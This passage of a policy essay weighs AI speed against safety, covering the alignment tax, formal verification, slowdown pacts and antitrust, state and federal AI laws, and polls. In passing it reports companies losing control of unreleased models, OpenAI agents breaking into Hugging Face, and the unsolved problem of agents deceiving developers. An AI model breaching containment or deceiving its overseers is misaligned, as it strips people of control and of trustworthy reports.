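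Competition also kept most of the evidence from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The removals may have been justified, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a race usually becomes more dangerous when developers know more about each other's capabilities. But outsiders can't check METR's conclusions without that evidence, and governments would need similar evidence to decide when to intervene.

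Anthropic's change to its own safety policy suggests that caution does put a company at a disadvantage against its rivals. The company had committed to slow down or stop, even if others didn't, when it couldn't give enough assurance that its models were safe. It dropped that commitment in the third version of the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, such as using strict biology filters and delaying Mythos, and argued that the company has far more influence on the industry when it is at the frontier.

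Anthropic took those steps and still stayed ahead, so caution can't have been a crippling disadvantage, at least for a leader. The race model predicts this, since a team with a larger lead can keep more of its precautions. A company in fourth place might not have been able to use the same filters and stay competitive.

### What safety training costs in capability

An "alignment tax" is the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave well. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. After they trained GPT-3 on people's preferences, it did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of the model's original training data back in. People also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this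 way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

A more recent experiment found a larger loss of performance. In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025) took a model that reasons at length before answering and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Training on examples with very short refusals reduced harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but it also lowered average accuracy on mathematics and science tests by about 31 percentage points. Training on examples that included the reasoning behind each answer lowered accuracy by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time.

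Neither method was better on both counts, which is consistent with a binding tradeoff. However, the researchers added safety training at the end, using a small set of examples, and a company that trains for both from the start may do better. Other methods, such as filtering hazardous biology out of the training data or running separate classifiers, have involved much smaller tradeoffs.

The size of the tax therefore depends heavily on the method, and nobody has measured a single overall figure. Most of these tests also concern refusals and general ability. They provide little evidence about what it would take to make sure that a very capable agent doesn't deceive its developers, because no one yet knows how to do that reliably.

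### When more capable AI makes software safer

AI progress can also make some safety measures easier to apply, such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a given property. Testing a program on every possible pair of 32-bit numbers would mean checking about 18 billion billion combinations, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion per second. A proof can cover all of them at once, and a computer can check each step.

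Until recently, formal verification took so much expert work that people mostly reserved it for small, critical programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). One proof shows that certain test programs for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

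A weaker model couldn't have done this, so in this case progress in capability directly improved safety. A company could use the same method to find and fix flaws in the software meant to isolate its agents, so that neither an agent nor a human attacker could exploit them.

But a proof covers only the property it states. Verified software can still fail if an administrator gives an agent a password it shouldn't have, or if the proof assumes something false about the hardware. No one can yet express "this model has good intentions" as a mathematical property and prove it about billions of trained parameters. Verification therefore eases the tradeoff between speed and safety for ordinary software security and for containing a model, but it does much less to ensure that the model itself behaves safely.

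### Slowing down together

When a cautious team risks losing to its rivals, a joint slowdown could make everyone safer without changing who wins. In the earlier example, team A led team B by 0.3, and competition pushed A's safety down to 0.3. If both teams agreed to full safety, A would still win, and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. But B could break the agreement and win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, with almost a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. The agreement therefore works only if A can check B's safety level, or if someone punishes B for cheating.

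In September 2026 Amodei called for something like this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk also responded favorably. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. One would expect this if the companies are in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, though it also looks hypocritical.

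American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release products more slowly is close to a textbook case of restricting output. Good motives may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies may still all slow down if each decides to do so independently.

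Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Within days, a lawsuit cited both statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives held similar opinions.

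Critics object to a waiver on more than legal grounds. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest ways to structure safety talks until the government takes charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial races increase the danger, but points out that Anthropic is winning the current race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that freezes every company's position benefits the leader most. It could also protect the leading companies from new competitors and let them charge more for older models.

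The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might let companies share methods for testing models or warn each other about dangerous behavior, while forbidding them to agree on release dates. That would help with testing and safeguards, but most of the pressure to move quickly would remain. A law that set the same safety requirements for every developer would do more, without requiring companies to reach an agreement.

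A law or agreement in the United States would not bind developers elsewhere. If the leading American companies stopped their research for six months while foreign developers were three months behind and kept going at the same speed, the foreign developers would catch up halfway through and end up three months ahead. They might slow down, since they learn partly by copying the leaders, but a pause much longer than the lead would still have to include them.

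## How the tradeoff is used in political argument

A politician who warns that regulation will make the United States lose its lead in AI may be describing a real constraint or just trying to end the discussion. To tell which, listeners can ask how regulation would have this effect, how large the effect would be, and what observation would count against the claim. Economists had answers to all three questions for the monetary trilemma, so they could test it on interest rates.

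Suppose a senator opposes a licensing law because "China will win". People could check the claim if the senator said that licensing will set American developers back two months a year, that Chinese developers are three months behind, and that they will therefore catch up in 18 months. If the law passes and the gap hasn't narrowed by then, the senator was wrong.

A supporter who calls the choice false should be equally specific. They might say that hospitals avoid AI because nobody is accountable for its errors, that clear rules would raise adoption by 10%, and that adoption should therefore grow faster in states with rules than in states without them.

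A claim that fails this test can still be true, since people speaking in public rarely have time to give numbers, but nobody can check it until someone supplies the missing parts.

### Slogans on both sides

President Trump has resisted slowing AI development on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Chatham House finds that people often answer calls for a slowdown this way. The mechanism is plausible, because a rival that keeps going will catch up with a developer that stops.

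The argument that regulating AI would help China catch up lacks an estimate of how much of the lead would be lost. A law that only postpones releases barely reduces a company's technical lead, while a law that slows research itself by 10% would eliminate a three-month lead in two and a half years. The argument is much stronger against the second law, but people use the same slogan against both.

The claim that the tradeoff is false has similar gaps. The venture capital firm a16z complains that debates in Washington present "a series of false choices", including one between innovation and safety. Yet in 2024 it campaigned against a California safety bill, arguing that the bill would harm innovation. Both positions can be right if some safety laws harm innovation a lot and others harm it little. In that case the choice is false only for the laws that do little harm, and it is more useful to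 ask which laws those are.

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) also has a section titled "A False Choice". It proposes that government and industry set standards together and that private auditors check compliance. It argues that predictable rules help businesses, and Cambridge's biotechnology firms are a real example of this mechanism. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organization Fathom, likewise said of a federal bill that "we can move fast and still get this right". Freedman expects competing private verifiers to adapt faster than fixed rules could. One test would be to compare how long verifiers and government staff take to examine the same model, and how many faults each finds.

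Bengio and Privitera's essay and the Collective Intelligence Project's whitepaper claim that progress, safety and democracy are compatible. Readers also can't check this claim until someone estimates how large the tradeoffs are.

### Predictions about four laws

Politicians and companies have made many predictions about AI laws, but few of those laws have been in force long enough to test them.

| Law | Opponents expected | Supporters expected | What has happened |
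|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Slower innovation, and engineers leaving the state | Protection from catastrophes at little cost | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Extra costs and overlapping rules | More openness about risks, with a light burden | In force since January 2026, with no visible slowdown |
| New York's RAISE Act | A patchwork of state rules | Protection that Congress had failed to provide | Takes effect in January 2027 |
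| The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Europe falling further behind | Greater trust, and other countries copying the rules | Postponed before they took effect |

SB 1047 would have made developers of large models submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and accept liability for harms, as Tran (2025) explains in *The Age of AI Anxiety*. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener had a good answer to the claim that people would leave. He replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its head office.

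Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto left both sides' predictions untested. AI companies stayed in California afterward, but opponents had predicted an exodus only if the bill passed.

State legislators then shifted from liability toward transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess and limit serious risks, and it protects whistleblowers. Major companies opposed it, but Anthropic and some critics of the earlier bill, SB 1047, endorsed it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53 as more realistic, according to Tran. He evidently objected to particular provisions of SB 1047, since a general belief that safety laws kill innovation would have led him to oppose both bills.

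### What SB 53 has cost so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, released new models that June, September and November, and METR found that the company's progress had sped up. The law therefore didn't slow Anthropic's progress by much. It could have slowed it a little, because METR's estimate of the speedup was too imprecise to rule out a 5% loss. A federal export order, not the state law, interrupted Fable 5 that summer.

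Compliance also probably costs little for the companies with the heaviest duties, which have annual revenue above $500 million. If one of them hired 20 people at $500,000 a year each to deal with the law, it would spend $10 million a year, or at most 2% of its revenue. The staffing figures are invented, but the real ones would have to be many times larger to make a company leave the state. By comparison, Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026.

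Supporters can't claim much success for SB 53 either. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which the companies had lost control of unreleased models. SB 53 had then been in force for more than eight months. The groups want stricter laws, so they have reason to stress the failings of existing ones. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and a published safety plan can't make a company's containment work.

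SB 53 may have cost little because it mostly requires companies to describe their precautions, and the largest developers had already begun publishing such descriptions voluntarily. Its record provides almost no evidence of what SB 1047's audits and liability would have cost or prevented.

### New York and the patchwork argument

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, campaigned against Bores, who lost. The donors clearly expected such laws to be costly, or feared that stricter ones would follow, but their spending isn't evidence that they were right.

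Opponents of state AI laws often object less to any single law than to having many. They argue that differing rules raise the cost of selling across a border, which is also the mechanism behind Rodrik's trilemma. For AI, the size of that cost depends on how much the rules differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with a federal draft from June 2026 and finds differences such as whether a reportable safety incident must have caused actual harm. A company could handle that difference by reporting every incident that meets the broadest definition. Differing laws would be a much bigger problem if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's, and opponents could make their case by identifying such a conflict.

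Congress has tried several times to override, or "preempt", state laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Opponents included the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

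The June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, combined preemption with federal safety rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI similarly objected, in ArcaMax's report on the draft, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a revised bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden only new state laws on subjects such as audits and incident reports. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September were still pairing preemption with a power to block unsafe models.

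Preemption also reduces public input, because state legislatures are one of the places where voters have a say over AI. If a federal law overrides state rules, Californians can't choose stricter ones even if a majority wants them. Giving up this input for the sake of progress is worthwhile only if the patchwork of state rules is slowing companies down.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. One reason it gave was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Finishing the standards would remove that reason for delay without weakening any protection.

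Worries about competitiveness also played a part. Chatham House reports that France and Germany had lobbied for this reason to weaken the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Tran calls the result a "diluted compromise".

The postponement also kept researchers from checking whether the high-risk rules reduced product launches or investment in the affected uses. Supporters hoped other countries would copy the Act, but Chatham House finds that many potential imitators have so far turned to other approaches.

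European regulation has delayed some AI products, but the best-known cases involve laws that aren't specific to AI. Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to EU iPhones about five months after their American launch and blamed EU competition law. Meta's AI assistant arrived nearly a year late, largely because of a dispute over privacy. Both delays reduced Europeans' access to the technology but did not slow its development, since the companies kept working on it and selling it elsewhere.

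### Who gains from each argument

Nearly everyone who speaks about the tradeoff has a stake in it. a16z invests in AI startups, which could lose value if rules delay their products. Carvão is a former IBM executive who advises startups and invests venture capital. Safety groups depend on donors who think the dangers are serious.

Anthropic has interests on both sides. It has publicly supported regulation, but it also gave members of Congress a confidential draft bill that would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results.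 The high threshold would protect Anthropic's releases, and rules that match what it already does would mostly burden its rivals. But the draft would also subject Anthropic to outside evaluation, and it could be good policy even if it helps the company.

AI companies know more than anyone about what compliance costs them, but they also have the most reason to exaggerate it. Their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, and readers can check their estimates by comparing what they tell legislators with what they tell investors. A company has good reason to overstate a law's cost to legislators and play it down to investors, so an estimate that stays the same for both deserves more trust.

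### Polls on speed and safety

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but pollsters have seldom asked them what they would give up to slow it down. The latest national polls include AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another, commissioned by Bores's new organization. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competition with China, asked about the tradeoff most directly in an older poll.

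| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop fast |
| Gold, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |
| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
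| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The results all favor caution, but the questions make caution easy to choose because none of them mentions a downside. People might answer differently if the slower option meant that a cancer drug arrived a year later, or if the faster one came with an estimate of the chance of disaster. "Safety" could also mean anything from protecting children to preventing human extinction. And many people may not feel strongly about the issue, since the voters in Gold's report ranked AI last among 13 issues.

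Still, the majorities are large enough that a public with real power over AI would probably choose to slow it down. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of 1,000 respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community, much like the voters who backed limits in November. People who say public input would slow AI are therefore probably right, though most of the slowdown would come from the public's own choice rather than from the process of consulting it.

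### Do the camps disagree as much as they think?

False polarization means that opposing groups think they are further apart than they are. In a 1995 study, Robert Robinson and colleagues asked people on both sides of political disputes such as abortion for their own views and their guesses about the other side's, and found that both sides overestimated the gap. In 2019, the research group More in Common found that Democrats and Republicans thought about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%.

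Democratic and Republican voters have similar views on AI. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety first. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about half said the same of technological innovation. The shares were similar in both parties. Given these totals, at least three in ten adults must have rated both goals that highly.

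Some of the disagreement is real. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and they also differed over how much weight to give competition with other countries and environmental harm.

People who argue about AI professionally may be further apart than voters are. Tran describes three camps: accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly; safetyists, who fear a catastrophe; and skeptics, who see AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary harms. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources. Part of the dispute may arise because people don't know the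 other camps' arguments.

Skeptics also worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, so the two kinds of safety don't seem to compete for attention, at least among the public.

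This is evidence of shared values, but it doesn't show that the camps underestimate how much they share. To show that, researchers would have to ask safetyists how many accelerationists would accept mandatory testing, ask accelerationists how many safetyists want to halt AI forever, and compare the guesses with each camp's actual answers. Even if both camps guessed badly, correcting them wouldn't settle the factual disputes about how dangerous AI is and how much a safety law would cost.

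### Three federal bills and what they assume

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from that summer's drafts. By leaving those laws in place, the sponsors are betting that differing state rules won't slow companies much.

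Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act assumes the least conflict between progress and safety. It relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the July version but hasn't formally joined the new one, wanted rules that would keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If most dangers come from carelessness that outsiders can spot, this approach could make AI safer without slowing progress much. It would do much less about a danger that companies understand but can't fix without slowing down.

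Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would involve some delay, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that the law should require independent monitors at every AI company. This would ease competitive pressure, since no company would lose ground to a domestic rival that skipped the monitoring. How much delay the bill would add depends mainly on how long approval takes and whether the review can run alongside a company's own tests. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, so it might add little to the delays companies now face.

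The SAFE AI Act treats speed itself as a danger. Regulators could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources it puts into development. Government evaluators would also work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release.

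A limit on growth makes sense if safeguards can't keep up with capabilities, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest they may not. But a limit directly slows progress, and American developers would lose ground to any foreign rivals that didn't slow down. The sponsors are therefore assuming that the safety gained is worth that loss, or that other countries will slow down too.

They also seem to assume there is time to set this up. The government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the rate METR currently estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times before then, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.
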